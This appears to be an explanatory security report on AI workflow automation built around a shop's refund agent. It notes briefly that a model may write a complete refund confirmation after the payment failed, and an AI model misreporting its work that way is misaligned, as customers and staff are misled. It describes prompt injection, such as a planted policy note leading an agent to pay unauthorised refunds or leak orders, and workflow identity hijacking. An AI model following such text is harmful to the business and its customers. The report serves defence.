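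Backup providers can fail too. Wu's system switched providers automatically when its main model was unavailable, but daytime jobs had used up the second provider's free allowance. The evening digest failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The provider's response gave the real cause, but the software between the provider and the user discarded it.

### Loops

An agent can keep calling tools without getting any closer to an answer. If the lookup tool finds no order 20417, the model might try the number with a prefix, then with spaces, and then search by the customer's name. Some retrying is useful, since stopping too early was a common cause of failure in AutomationBench. But each attempt costs money, and a model that misinterprets the tool's response may repeat the same call until it reaches a limit.

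Setting that limit is difficult. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 tool calls over 14 turns per AutomationBench task, and GPT-5.5 averaged 49 calls over 25 turns. n8n's default limit of 10 turns would interrupt both models on a typical task of this difficulty, though the kettle refund needs only four. Reaching the limit ends the step without reversing the agent's earlier actions. The agent may have paid the refund but not yet told the customer, who then writes again.

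Limits on a single run also can't stop a workflow from restarting itself through its own replies. Suppose a reply reaches a mailbox that sends an automatic "out of office" message quoting the original request. The sorting step may label that message a refund request, and the workflow replies again. Each run is short and successful, so it stays within the limits. To stop the loop, the shop needs a rule outside the model, such as ignoring automatic messages or limiting how many replies one address can receive in a day.

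### Retries and double payments

If the platform retries a refund after a timeout, it can pay the customer twice, with or without a model in the workflow. Many payment services prevent this by accepting a request number, usually called an idempotency key, with each payment. If a second request has the same number, the service returns the result of the first and does not pay again. The workflow therefore has to reuse the number when it retries a refund and use a new number for each separate refund.

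A suitable number comes from data that doesn't change, such as the ID of the incoming email. This prevents a duplicate refund when the step is retried, but two emails about one order would produce two numbers. A number based on the order, such as "refund-20417", prevents duplicates in both cases, though it would also block a legitimate second refund for another item in the order. Services may keep these numbers for only a limited time, so the shop should also record each refund in its order system and check for an earlier one before paying.

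A number based on model output is unreliable. Suppose the builder creates it by combining the order number with the reason the model extracted. On the first run, the reason is "leaking kettle". If someone replays the whole run after a timeout, the model may write "kettle leaks", which changes the number and makes the service treat the request as a new refund. Retrying only the payment step would be safe because the platform would reuse the stored reason.

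Agent steps are riskier because the model can retry a tool call on its own. If the refund tool reports a timeout, the model may call it again with slightly different inputs. The builder should therefore set the request number from the trigger or inside the tool, rather than let the model fill it in.

### Error handling that hides faults

Tang and colleagues found error handling in only 1,829 of 6,003 publicly shared n8n workflows, or about 30%. To find out how much of it concerned models, they traced each workflow backwards from its error-handling points, and counted a point only if they reached a model before a tool or another error handler. This left 684 workflows, or 11% of the total. The method may miss some relevant cases, but it also counts settings that respond only when a step reports an error. Such a setting does nothing if the model returns the wrong order number in the correct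 format.

Builders mostly handled errors with settings on individual steps. Of 5,383 error-handling points, 2,608 controlled what happens after an error, 1,854 retried the step, and 1,575 made a step produce output even when it had no normal data to pass on. Some points combined several settings. There were only 111 steps that deliberately stop a run with an error and 100 triggers that start a separate workflow when something fails.

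The setting that lets a run continue after an error can hide the error. The refund workflow needs to continue when the search finds no order. If the builder also lets it continue when the search fails, the later steps receive the same empty result in both cases. While the order system is down, the workflow sends every customer a reply that their order does not exist.

A failure can be harder to notice when a later step is a language model. Suppose a refund fails and the run continues to the step that writes the reply. A fixed template would leave a blank for the payment reference, and the customer might ask about it. A model can write a complete message without the reference: "We've refunded your $48.00, and it should arrive within five days." The builder can avoid this by letting the run continue after a failed search only if the search found nothing, and sending every other error to a member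 of staff. A failed refund should stop the run before the workflow writes a reply.

Error handling can also disable the checks that builders add for safety. In Wu's system, an automated edit added a validation check to eight scripts but left out a line that the check needed. The check crashed in all eight. Another safeguard, designed to keep jobs running if a check failed, skipped it each time, and the system's tests kept passing.

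## How can an outsider make a workflow act for them?

The error counts for the refund workflow so far cover only honest customers. But anyone can email a support inbox or type whatever they like into a public form. Once a language model reads that text, the sender can influence a workflow that has far more access than they do. The shop's workflow can look up every order and pay out money from the shop's account, because the builder gave it credentials for both.

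An outsider can use that access either to write text that the model treats as instructions or to make an ordinary request that the workflow should refuse from that particular person but doesn't.

### Why a model may follow instructions in an email

Before it calls the model, the platform combines the builder's instructions with the customer's email. The model processes the combined text as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, and predicts which token comes next. It does this even if the builder puts the email under its own heading and the provider marks which parts came from the builder. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model, "there is only ever 'next token'".

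Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as instructions. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites the NCSC's example of a job application with hidden text that tells a screening system to approve the candidate. In the shop's case, an email about a leaking kettle might include a paragraph that looks like a note from management describing a more generous refund policy. An employee would wonder why a customer was sending management notes. The model might treat the paragraph as part of the complaint, or it might apply the new policy.

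SQL injection is an older, similar attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data. Language models don't separate instructions from data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists approaches that researchers are trying: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking which text is data. All of them add a distinction that the technology doesn't make, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

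Partial resistance also protects less against an attacker than against honest mistakes, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises organisations to reduce both the risk and the impact of prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

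### What injected text can do in the refund workflow

The damage depends on what the workflow lets the model decide. In the version with three model steps, injected text can change the category, the extracted fields or the wording of the reply. Changing the extracted fields gains the sender very little, because they could state the order number and the sum they want in the message, and the fixed branch would apply the same refund rules either way.

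The reply is more exposed. The model writes it from the customer's email, the outcome and the payment reference, so injected text might produce an insult or the promise of a gift voucher. It can't reveal another customer's address, because the prompt doesn't contain one. But if the builder mapped the whole order record into the step, a sender who quoted someone else's order number might get that person's address in the reply.

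In the version with one agent step, the same paragraph about a new policy could cause much more harm, because no fixed branch enforces the 30-day limit. The model might refund a 90-day-old order, refund several orders in one run, or look up another customer's order and send the details to the attacker. The run log would list each of these tool calls as successful.

The attacker can send a refund to their own bank account if the refund tool accepts an account number as an input. If the payment service returns money only to the card that paid, a refund on a stranger's order costs the shop $48.00 and benefits the stranger instead.

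### Three conditions for harm

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hijackable workflow similarly: outside input enters the prompt, the run has access to sensitive credentials, and the agent can obtain and disclose them.

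Both definitions concern stolen information. A refund workflow can also lose money, so the conditions need to be slightly broader here:

1. Text from outside reaches the model.
2. The run can reach something valuable, such as customer records or a payment account.
3. The run can act on it or send data out.

The agent version of the refund workflow meets all three. The shop could remove any one of them, with different results.

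| Condition removed | Change to the workflow | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Customers use the three-box form, and no model reads it | Nothing, since there is no model to influence |
| Something valuable | The agent has no lookup or refund tool and sees only the public returns policy | Change the wording of a reply |
| Ability to act or send | The agent can look up orders but only saves a draft for staff | Put false or private information in the draft |

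The first condition covers more than the email. Text that a customer typed into a delivery-instructions box months ago reaches the model when the lookup tool returns the order. Attachments, product reviews and web pages also reach it if the agent has tools that read them. Having an employee start each run by hand doesn't remove the condition, because the model still reads the customer's text.

Removing the second condition is safe, but an agent that can't see any orders can do little more than explain the policy. The shop's staff would have to handle all 1,000 requests themselves.

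How to remove the third condition depends on which harm the shop wants to prevent. If the shop removes the refund tool, the agent can't issue refunds, but it can still look up a stranger's order and put the details in a reply. If the shop removes the reply tool instead, the agent can still issue refunds. Data can also leave through public comments, requests to outside servers and writes to connected services, according to Fendley and colleagues, so the agent could leak it through a spreadsheet that the shop shares with a supplier. And if an employee sends the agent's drafts without reading them, the third condition holds again.

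### Hijackable workflows in public collections

Fendley and colleagues searched 112,568 public GitHub workflows and all 9,154 templates in n8n's public gallery for ones that an outsider could hijack. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and a workflow there starts when something happens in a project, such as a new comment. Strangers can often comment on public projects. The researchers assumed an attacker who could post comments, submit forms and send emails, but could not edit or approve workflows.

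The researchers found 4,174 hijackable GitHub workflows and eight hijackable n8n templates. They ran their tests in isolated or private copies with fake credentials, so the counts show what an outsider could do but not how often it happens. They reported the flaws to the vendors, and several, including GitHub, Google and Anthropic, acknowledged the reports, fixed flaws or gave rewards.

The counts work out at 3.7% of the GitHub workflows and 0.09% of the n8n templates, but the gap doesn't show that n8n is 40 times safer, because neither total is limited to workflows that use a language model. The GitHub collection includes workflows from any project changed in the past year, and many of them probably just test or publish code. If one in ten used an agent, 37% of those would be hijackable; if half did, 7.4% would be. Models are clearly common in n8n's gallery, where Tang and colleagues found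 6,003 templates that contain one, so the two totals probably include very different shares of workflows that an outsider could hijack in this way.

The counts from the two collections also measure different things. The GitHub workflows belong to active projects, while an n8n template does nothing until someone copies it and adds credentials. If a thousand businesses copied one unsafe template, it would still count once. On GitHub, each project's workflow counts separately. The GitHub findings involve 15 widely used components, so a flaw in one popular component can add hundreds to the total.

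A workflow counts as hijackable only if the researchers' software hijacked it. Some of the other 9,146 n8n templates may be unsafe in ways the software missed, and others could become unsafe when a user connects them to a public inbox.

The n8n findings show how much the choice of tool matters. One template let people ask a database questions through a chat, and an outsider could use the chat to run their own database commands. Another, a Telegram chatbot, had a tool that runs commands on the server. Injected text can do far more through tools this general than through a tool that accepts one order number and returns one order.

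### When a polite request is enough

Suppose someone writes to the shop and asks for the delivery address on order 20417. The agent has a lookup tool and instructions to help customers with their orders, so it replies with the address, even though the sender could be someone the buyer is hiding from. Nobody has manipulated the model, and it has done what the builder asked.

Noma Labs, the research group of the security company Noma, introduced the name Workflow Identity Hijacking for this attack in a blog post by Sasi Levi on September 9, 2026. According to *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026), the attacker sends harmless-looking requests through entry points that don't verify identity, such as support inboxes, web forms and shared documents. In an example from IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, an attacker writes to a company's public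 support address and receives sensitive information from the finance director's latest email. The attacker needs only the support address, provided the workflow has access to the director's mailbox.

Levi contrasts this with prompt injection, which changes how the model follows instructions. Workflow identity hijacking, he writes in a passage quoted by IT Brew, "exploits whose authority the workflow uses when executing a valid request". A finance director could reasonably ask for a summary of her own latest email, but the same request from a stranger should be refused. A model that receives only the text of the request can't tell which of them sent it. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust makes the same point in Alger's article and adds that deciding who may make a request was never the model's role.

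When the workflow contacts the order system, the system authenticates it by confirming that its credential is genuine. Nobody checks whether the person who wrote the email is authorised to see the order. The builder could tell the agent to discuss an order only with its buyer, but a stranger could claim to be the buyer, and the model could judge that claim only from what the stranger wrote.

This also makes the problem hard to detect. A filter for injected instructions finds none, and the run log shows a valid credential, a successful lookup and a sent reply. In Alger's article, Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio suggests that companies plant fake records that no authorised workflow has a reason to open. The shop could add an order with an invented buyer and alert staff whenever a run looks it up. That might catch someone working through order numbers, but it won't catch someone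 who asks about a single real order.

### An old problem with a new name

Bradley Smith, also of BeyondTrust, points out in Alger's article that security specialists have called this the confused deputy problem since 1988. The deputy is a program that has rights of its own and carries out requests for others. Suppose a program can write to a company's billing file, and a user who lacks that right asks it to save a report under the billing file's name. If the program checks only its own rights, it overwrites the billing file.

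The shop's original workflow has the same flaw, even though it uses no model. Its refund rules cover the order, the date and the amount, but not who submits the form, so anyone who knows the number and price of a recent order can trigger a refund on it. Adding a model makes the flaw more serious, because the form accepts only one kind of request, while an agent accepts any request its tools can carry out.

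Others had connected the old problem with AI before Noma's post. In December 2025 the NCSC recommended treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". By that account, both routes are versions of one problem, since in each an outsider benefits from rights that only the workflow has. Schneider's *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap* cites the 2026 list of AI agent risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. One entry, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers agents that inherit the rights of a user or a system. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (June 2026) had already described the main remedy, taking the requester's identity from the login instead of the conversation.

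The underlying problem isn't new, and Noma's contribution is fairly narrow. Noma says it found a case in Google Workflows and that Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix. If so, the problem had reached a product from one of the largest software companies. The separate name is also useful because a company that has bought protection against prompt injection might otherwise assume it is covered.

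Noma sells security products, however, and the specialists in Alger's article work for other security vendors, so they all stand to gain if customers believe this is a new category of attack. Neither article gives the number of exposed workflows or describes a theft by a real attacker. The shop can test the claim itself by having an employee write to its inbox from a private address, ask about a colleague's order, and check the reply.

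### Limiting what the workflow can do for a stranger

The Record notes that the traditional fixes for a confused deputy don't apply to language models. A programmer can rely on a check added to an ordinary program, but a check in a model's instructions is only more text, which the model may not follow. The shop can still enforce the check outside the model, through the workflow's fixed steps and credentials.

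Smith suggests that a company first list all its AI workflows and identify, for each one, the least trusted person who can give it text to read. For the refund workflow, that is anyone with an email address. The company should then assume that this person is hostile and work out what the workflow could do for them. He estimates that this review takes a week and that the engineering work that follows takes several quarters.

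Fendley and colleagues recommend letting only authorised users start an agent with sensitive access, or requiring approval first. This suits a software project with a known group of maintainers, but a shop's refund inbox has to accept messages from strangers, so the shop needs to limit what each message can make the workflow do.

#### Separate, narrow credentials

A narrow credential permits only the operations that one workflow needs. An ordinary Zapier connection to the payment account permits much more. The shop could instead create one key that only reads orders and another that only issues refunds, if both services offer limited keys. Stack Overflow gives a similar example, saying that a token for summarising a customer's open support tickets should not work for refunding that customer's last order.

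Google does this automatically in Workspace Studio, its tool for building workflows around Gmail and other Google office applications. According to *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026), each workflow gets its own credential with only part of its owner's permissions. A workflow that sends email through Gmail can't open files in Google Drive, even if injected text contains an instruction to do so. Administrators can also withdraw one permission from one workflow.

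This keeps an attack on one application from spreading to others, but it wouldn't have stopped the request for the finance director's email, which needs only email access. Quinney acknowledges that an attacker who compromises a Gmail workflow could still reach the user's whole mailbox. Google has a separate approval setting for messages to people outside the organisation, which could catch that case. The shop has the same problem with orders, because a key that can read order 20417 can usually read all the others.

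#### Checking the requester's own rights

To limit a run to one customer's orders, the workflow has to establish who the customer is without relying on the message. In Stack Overflow's example, an attacker tries to get an AI agent to send a password reset link to a new email address. The program takes the requester's identity from the login session, which the attacker's messages can't alter, however persuasive they are.

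In IT Brew, Levi recommends checking the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, and dropping messages from outside the organisation. This would work for an assistant that serves only the finance department, but it would be useless to the shop, whose customers are all outsiders. A builder who uses this check should make it a fixed filter, because the sender's text can influence a model that performs it.

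The shop could instead add a rule to its branch requiring the sender's address to match the address on the order. People can forge the visible sender of an email, so the rule is only as reliable as the mail provider's checks for forgery. A safer design sends a confirmation link to the address on the order and continues only after someone clicks it. This also protects the web form, where anyone can enter someone else's address. However, it adds a step for every honest customer, and those who no longer use the address on their order will need help from staff.

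Haber recommends giving the workflow a short-lived credential tied to the person who made the request. The order system would then return only that person's orders, whatever query the model produced. This is the strongest version of the check, but a small shop's order system may not be able to issue such credentials.

#### Read-only access

A workflow with a read-only credential can look up records but can't change them. If the shop's agent only answers questions about deliveries, read-only access prevents it from issuing refunds or altering orders, no matter what an email contains. Read-only access doesn't keep the records private, though, and in the finance director example, reading the email was all the attacker needed.

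Haber therefore advises companies to separate reading from sending. In the shop, an agent with access to the order records could write summaries that only staff see. A separate step without that access could answer customers using the outcome and the payment reference. The summaries may still contain injected text, so the shop shouldn't pass them to another model that can issue refunds.

#### Inputs that the builder fixes

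Fixing a tool's inputs also limits what injected text can change. Once fixed steps have confirmed the requester and found the order, the builder can have the workflow fill in the refund tool's order number, amount and destination from that result. The model then decides little more than whether to request a refund. Injected text could still trigger a refund on an old order unless the tool checks the date, but it couldn't choose a different order or a larger sum.

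If the reply address always comes from the trigger, the agent can't send a customer's details to anyone but the sender. But in both kinds of attack the sender is usually the attacker, who could still receive another customer's details. To prevent this, the builder also has to set the order number in the lookup tool so that the agent can't choose it.

The table shows what would happen to three emails if the shop confirmed the requester, fixed the inputs of both tools and put the date check inside the refund tool.

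| Email | Agent with full access | Agent with these limits |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for the address on order 20417 | May send it | The buyer never clicks the confirmation link, so the run stops before the lookup |
| A buyer includes an invented policy to get a refund after 90 days | May pay | The refund tool rejects the order |
| A buyer's email contains instructions to refund five other orders | May refund all five | The tool can refund only the buyer's own order |

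#### Keeping the access narrow

Companies often fail to maintain such limits. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that the agents people build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. The finding comes from Nudge Security, another security vendor. A workflow given an employee's login has all of that employee's access from the first day, including access the job never needed.

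Even a credential that starts with narrow permissions can gain more over time. Help Net Security's *AI is flooding IAM systems with new identities* (2026) summarises a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that the permissions of AI systems tend to accumulate and that no single team consistently manages them from creation to removal. A leaked credential may keep working for hours or days while staff find out who owns it and which systems depend on it. If each of the shop's workflows has its own key, staff can find this out much faster, and revoking the key stops only one workflow.

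## What happens when the platform itself is broken into or misused?

Giving each workflow its own key limits the damage if one key leaks. It helps much less if someone breaks into the platform, because the platform stores all the keys. The shop's server holds the keys to its mailbox, order system and payment account. An intruder who copies them can issue refunds from another computer, and the run log won't record the refunds because no workflow ran.

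An intruder who breaks into the platform gains more if the company has connected more applications to it. Cyera, a security company that found one of the n8n flaws described below, gives the example of a firm where more than 10,000 employees can all use a single n8n server. Whoever takes over that server gets "the keys to everything", Cyera warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers*.

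When a workflow has AI steps, the server also holds the keys to the company's model accounts, and the prompts and answers pass through it. Someone who steals a model key can use it at the company's expense. In the refund workflow, the prompts include every customer's email.

An intruder could also tamper with the AI steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* (2026) reports that researchers at Pillar Security found two n8n flaws that would have let an attacker read prompts, change answers and reroute traffic between n8n and the model. In the agent version of the refund workflow, the attacker could add an instruction to the system message to approve any refund for one customer. Other customers' requests would be handled as before, so the shop's test emails would show nothing unusual. Pillar's Eilon Cohen says such changes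 are possible "while the workflows continue functioning normally".

The shop could catch an altered prompt by keeping a copy of its prompts elsewhere and regularly comparing it with the ones in use. Pillar also recommends watching for new outbound connections and for changes to the address n8n uses to contact the model. Pillar is warning about what an intruder could do, and its article describes no actual case.

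### The n8n flaws, in order

Publicly known software flaws have a CVE number and usually a severity score of up to 10. The n8n flaw CVE-2026-21858, which Cyera named Ni8mare, scored 10.0. Cyera reported it on November 9, 2025, and n8n released a fix nine days later.

The flaw affected workflows that started with an n8n form and ended by returning a file. Anyone who could open the form could read files on the server without logging in. In some cases they could then gain administrator access, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). After publishing its advisory, n8n found that forms without an upload box were vulnerable too. The flaw did not involve a language model. The shop's web form, which protects it from prompt injection, could have given an intruder access if it returned a receipt for customers to download.

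n8n announced the flaw on January 7, 2026, 50 days after the fix. n8n's *Security Advisory* explains that the company wanted to give customers time to update and to reduce the risk of widespread attacks. The delay protected people who install every update. Those who update only after a security warning got no head start, because an outside researcher published working attack code on the day of the announcement, according to Rapid7. An earlier warning would have had its own cost, since it would have alerted attackers when fewer servers had the fix.

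Official advisories did not confirm any attacks through Ni8mare in the following week. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) mentions public attack code but no victims. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) also lists only attack code under "Known Exploitation". Bangladesh's incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, does claim "real-world targeting and compromise" in *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh* (2026). However, its evidence is 35 internet addresses that either hosted a vulnerable server or showed signs of an attack, so most or all of them may not have been attacked.

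Another flaw, CVE-2025-68613, became public on December 19, 2025, before Ni8mare did. It let a logged-in user run their own commands on the server. NIST's *CVE-2025-68613*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists version 1.121.0 as affected. n8n had released that version in November to fix Ni8mare, so anyone who installed it promptly needed another update a month later.

Some of the public attack code got around the login requirement by combining the two flaws, according to the Canadian alert. It used Ni8mare to get in and CVE-2025-68613 to run commands. Someone without a login could therefore run commands on a server that had a vulnerable form and neither fix.

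Attackers have used CVE-2025-68613. *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) reports that in mid-January 2026 the internet company Akamai saw attempts on the decoy servers it runs to attract attackers. The attempts came from Zerobot, malicious software that adds the machines it infects to a network under the attacker's control. Such software usually targets cameras and routers, which rarely store credentials for a company's other systems.

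On March 11, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. The listing is stronger evidence of exploitation than the attempts on decoys, which don't show that anyone broke into a real company. This was the first n8n flaw in the catalogue, according to The Hacker News (2026), so CISA had not listed Ni8mare by then. Neither Akamai nor the catalogue entry gives a number of victims.

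n8n's December fix was incomplete. Researchers found ways around it, and in early February n8n announced the remaining hole as CVE-2026-25049, with a severity of 9.4. Fatih Çelik, who had reported the original flaw, wrote in a technical analysis that the two "could be considered the same vulnerability", according to The Hacker News.

Reports disagree about who could exploit this flaw. TechRadar's *Critical n8n flaws discovered* refers to "unauthenticated" users, but n8n's maintainers say that the attacker needed a login and permission to create or change workflows. The confusion may have arisen because such a user could place the attack behind a public webhook, where anyone on the internet could trigger it.

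Advice on which version to install also differed. Pillar recommended 2.4.0 or later, but a second alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore lists every version before 2.5.2 as affected, except a corrected release of the older 1.x series. A company that stopped at 2.4.0 might have believed it was safe while running a version on the agency's list. Neither the Singapore alert nor TechRadar reported any attacks through this flaw.

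| Flaw | Fix released | Made public | Who could use it | Use in real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare) | November 18, 2025 | January 7, 2026 | Anyone who could open an affected form | Claimed in Bangladesh, otherwise unconfirmed |
| CVE-2025-68613 | December 2025 | December 19, 2025 | A logged-in user | Confirmed by CISA, March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-25049 | By early February 2026 | Early February 2026 | A logged-in user who could edit workflows | None reported in February 2026 |

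n8n announced 11 other flaws at the same time as CVE-2026-25049, five of them critical. All five required a login. A high count partly reflects how many people are looking: n8n credited as many as 10 researchers with finding CVE-2026-25049 alone, and it runs a programme that invites such reports.

Attackers have also targeted similar products. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, without having to log in. Two months later, *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) described attempts to install malicious software through Node-RED, another automation platform.

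### How many servers are exposed?

An exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach. Some exposure is unavoidable, because a webhook or public form has to accept data from outside. Estimates of the number of exposed n8n servers vary with the date, the method and what the researchers counted.

Cyera's figure came with the announcement of Ni8mare in January 2026. *New Vulnerability in n8n* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying the flaw was "impacting an estimated 100,000 servers globally". Infosecurity Magazine describes the same 100,000 as "potentially exposed", which is a weaker claim. A server was vulnerable to Ni8mare only if it ran an old version and had an active workflow with the right kind of form, and outsiders can't easily count those workflows.

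The other counts cover all the n8n servers that a scan could find, vulnerable or not. Intel 471 (2026) found 71,537 on March 16 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys, which scans the internet itself, found 113,926 in its 2026 report, whose figures for AI software date from July. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) gives the details. The difference of about 42,000 could come from growth or from the scanning methods. Censys's own totals for all exposed AI tools also vary with method. Its preview (Censys, 2026) counted over 294,000 internet addresses, while the final report counted 267,915 servers.

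Censys could read the version number on 89% of the exposed n8n servers. Of those, 76% (76,991 servers) ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The share of all exposed n8n servers running such a release was therefore between 68% and 79%, depending on how many of the servers with unreadable version numbers were up to date.

Censys counted servers with any flaw rated at least 9.0 in severity that became public between December 2025 and May 2026, so these percentages don't show how many were still open to Ni8mare. The median server was about four months behind the latest release, so in July it was probably running a version from around March. By then n8n had fixed all three flaws in the table, which suggests that much of the 76% comes from later flaws. According to Censys, more than 80 n8n vulnerabilities came to light in about nine months.

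Many critical flaws also require a login, so an attacker would first need a stolen password or a second flaw. Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable or compromised, and it inferred the flaws from version numbers without testing the servers. The count shows that most owners of exposed servers update too slowly, but it doesn't measure how many have had a break-in.

### Add-ons that steal keys

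A fully updated server is still at risk if its owner installs malicious software on it. n8n lets people write steps for applications it doesn't cover and share those steps as add-ons, known as community nodes. In January 2026, attackers published add-ons that imitated legitimate integrations. At least eight of these add-ons collected credentials while workflows ran, according to Hinton's summary of the Censys report.

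An add-on for the shop's payment service would need the shop's payment key, as any such step does. It could issue refunds correctly while also sending a copy of the key to its author, so testing a refund would not reveal the theft. The shop's best protection is to use n8n's built-in step where one exists, and otherwise to check that the payment service itself links to the add-on. A thief could also do less with a key that can only issue refunds to the card that paid.

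### Phishing through webhooks

Criminals can misuse a platform by opening an account, without breaking into it. n8n gives free developer accounts their own web addresses on its domain. People may trust a link to that domain, and spam filters may let it through, because many businesses use n8n.

Cisco Talos found phishing emails that exploited this trust between October 2025 and March 2026. In one campaign, the email appeared to share a Microsoft OneDrive folder, but the link led to an n8n webhook. The webhook returned a web page with a CAPTCHA, followed by a download button. The file came from another server, but to the victim's browser it appeared to come from n8n. Opening it installed an altered version of a legitimate remote management tool, which gave the attacker continuing access to the computer.

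Other senders put an invisible image in the email, with a webhook as the image's address. When the recipient's email program loaded the image, it contacted the webhook and revealed who had opened the message and some information about the device.

Talos reports that the number of emails with n8n webhook links was about 686% higher in March 2026 than in January 2025. It attributes only part of this rise to abuse. Legitimate use of n8n was growing too, and Talos doesn't say what share of the emails was malicious or how many people opened the files.

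Blocking n8n's whole domain would stop these links but also break legitimate workflows. Talos instead suggests an alert whenever a computer contacts an automation platform that isn't part of the organisation's approved workflows. If the shop uses n8n Cloud to email confirmation links before paying refunds, those links may share a domain with the phishing links, so careful customers have reason not to click them. Links on the shop's own domain would be easier for them to recognise.

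### What hosting leaves to the customer

Whether the vendor or the customer runs the server determines who has to do most of this work.

| Duty | Hosted by the vendor | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes | Vendor, though n8n Cloud customers may have to start an upgrade | Customer |
| Keeping intruders in one system from reaching others | Vendor, including separation between customers | Customer |
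| Deciding who can edit workflows | Customer | Customer |
| Replacing stolen keys | Customer | Customer |

Patching is the clearest advantage of a hosted service. n8n upgraded the Cloud servers affected by Ni8mare, while self-hosting customers had to install the fix themselves. But when a Cloud customer asked in the discussion below the advisory whether n8n always installs security fixes automatically, the answer was "Usually you need to update yourself." Zapier's customers don't have to update the platform, because Zapier runs one service for everyone and there is no server version to choose.

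Self-hosted servers can go without updates for a long time, sometimes because nobody in charge knows they exist. Cyera's *What Ni8mare Teaches Security Leaders About ShadowAI and Modern Risk* (2026) warns that organisations can have this problem without knowing they run n8n. News of a serious flaw does prompt owners to update. Censys found that a median of 1.9% of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded each month before a critical flaw became public in October 2024. The rate then rose to 38.4%. A small shop with no one to watch for such news therefore has a good reason to choose a hosted service.

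Isolation is harder to compare. A self-hosting shop can run n8n with few rights on its server and limited network access, which NIST's entry recommends as a stopgap when an immediate upgrade isn't possible. It can also put the server behind a proxy, a program that passes on only the requests the shop allows. Censys found that 67% of exposed n8n servers had no such protection. A proxy would keep strangers away from the login page, but it would not have stopped Ni8mare, which worked through the public forms. The Canadian alert advised restricting or disabling those forms and webhooks in the interim, which would mean the shop couldn't accept refund requests until it had updated n8n.

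With a hosted service, the customer relies on the vendor to keep each customer's data separate. Pillar warned that on n8n Cloud, one compromised user could potentially have reached other customers' data through the flaws it found. A break-in at a vendor could affect thousands of organisations, while one at a self-hosted server affects only the organisation that runs it. Customers can't inspect the vendor's defences, and outside scans are little help. Zapier's absence from Censys's figures is no evidence that it is safer, because its customers have no servers of their own for Censys to count.

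Under either arrangement, the customer controls who can edit workflows. That permission was enough to exploit several of the n8n flaws. In Cohen's words, "If you can create a workflow, you can own the server." The shop should therefore give editing rights to as few people and AI assistants as possible.

The customer also has to replace the keys, because they belong to its accounts with other companies. Installing a fix stops an intruder from using the flaw again, but a payment key they have already copied still works. Pillar advised anyone who had run an affected version to assume the stored credentials had leaked. For a self-hosting shop, the safest order is to update n8n, then change the encryption key that protects the stored credentials, and then create new keys at the payment service, the order system, the mail provider and the model provider. If it creates the new keys before updating,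 an intruder can copy those as well. The shop must also cancel the old keys at each service, since deleting them from n8n doesn't stop a copy from working.

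## Which automatic checks can stand between a model and an action?

A check between the model and the payment can catch a misread order number before it costs the shop money. Many workflows have no such check. Tang and colleagues traced the paths from models to outside actions, such as sending a message or writing to a database, in their 6,003 n8n templates. In 1,592 of them (26.5%), the model's output reached an action without passing through any step that parses, tests or routes it. In another 2,509, at least one path went through such a step, but some of these templates may also contain an unchecked path.

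Most of the checks below are fixed rules that the platform applies to the model's output. Text in an email can change the values a rule tests but not the rule itself.

### Form, source and record

The simplest rule requires certain fields to be present and have the right type. It catches an empty order number or a sentence where the workflow expects a number. It doesn't catch an invented order number that has the right type.

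A slightly stricter check limits which values are allowed. The builder can require a category from a fixed list, an order number of exactly five digits, or a sum above zero. The five-digit rule would reject a phone number that the model copied from the customer's signature. But a wrong value still passes if it meets the rule.

The builder can also compare an extracted value with the text it came from. If the model turns 20417 into 20471, a rule that looks for "20471" in the email won't find it. This rule sometimes rejects correct answers, for example when the customer wrote "20 417" or sent a photo of the receipt. A failed check should therefore send the request to staff, not trigger a refusal. If the email contains two order numbers, the rule can't determine which one the customer means.

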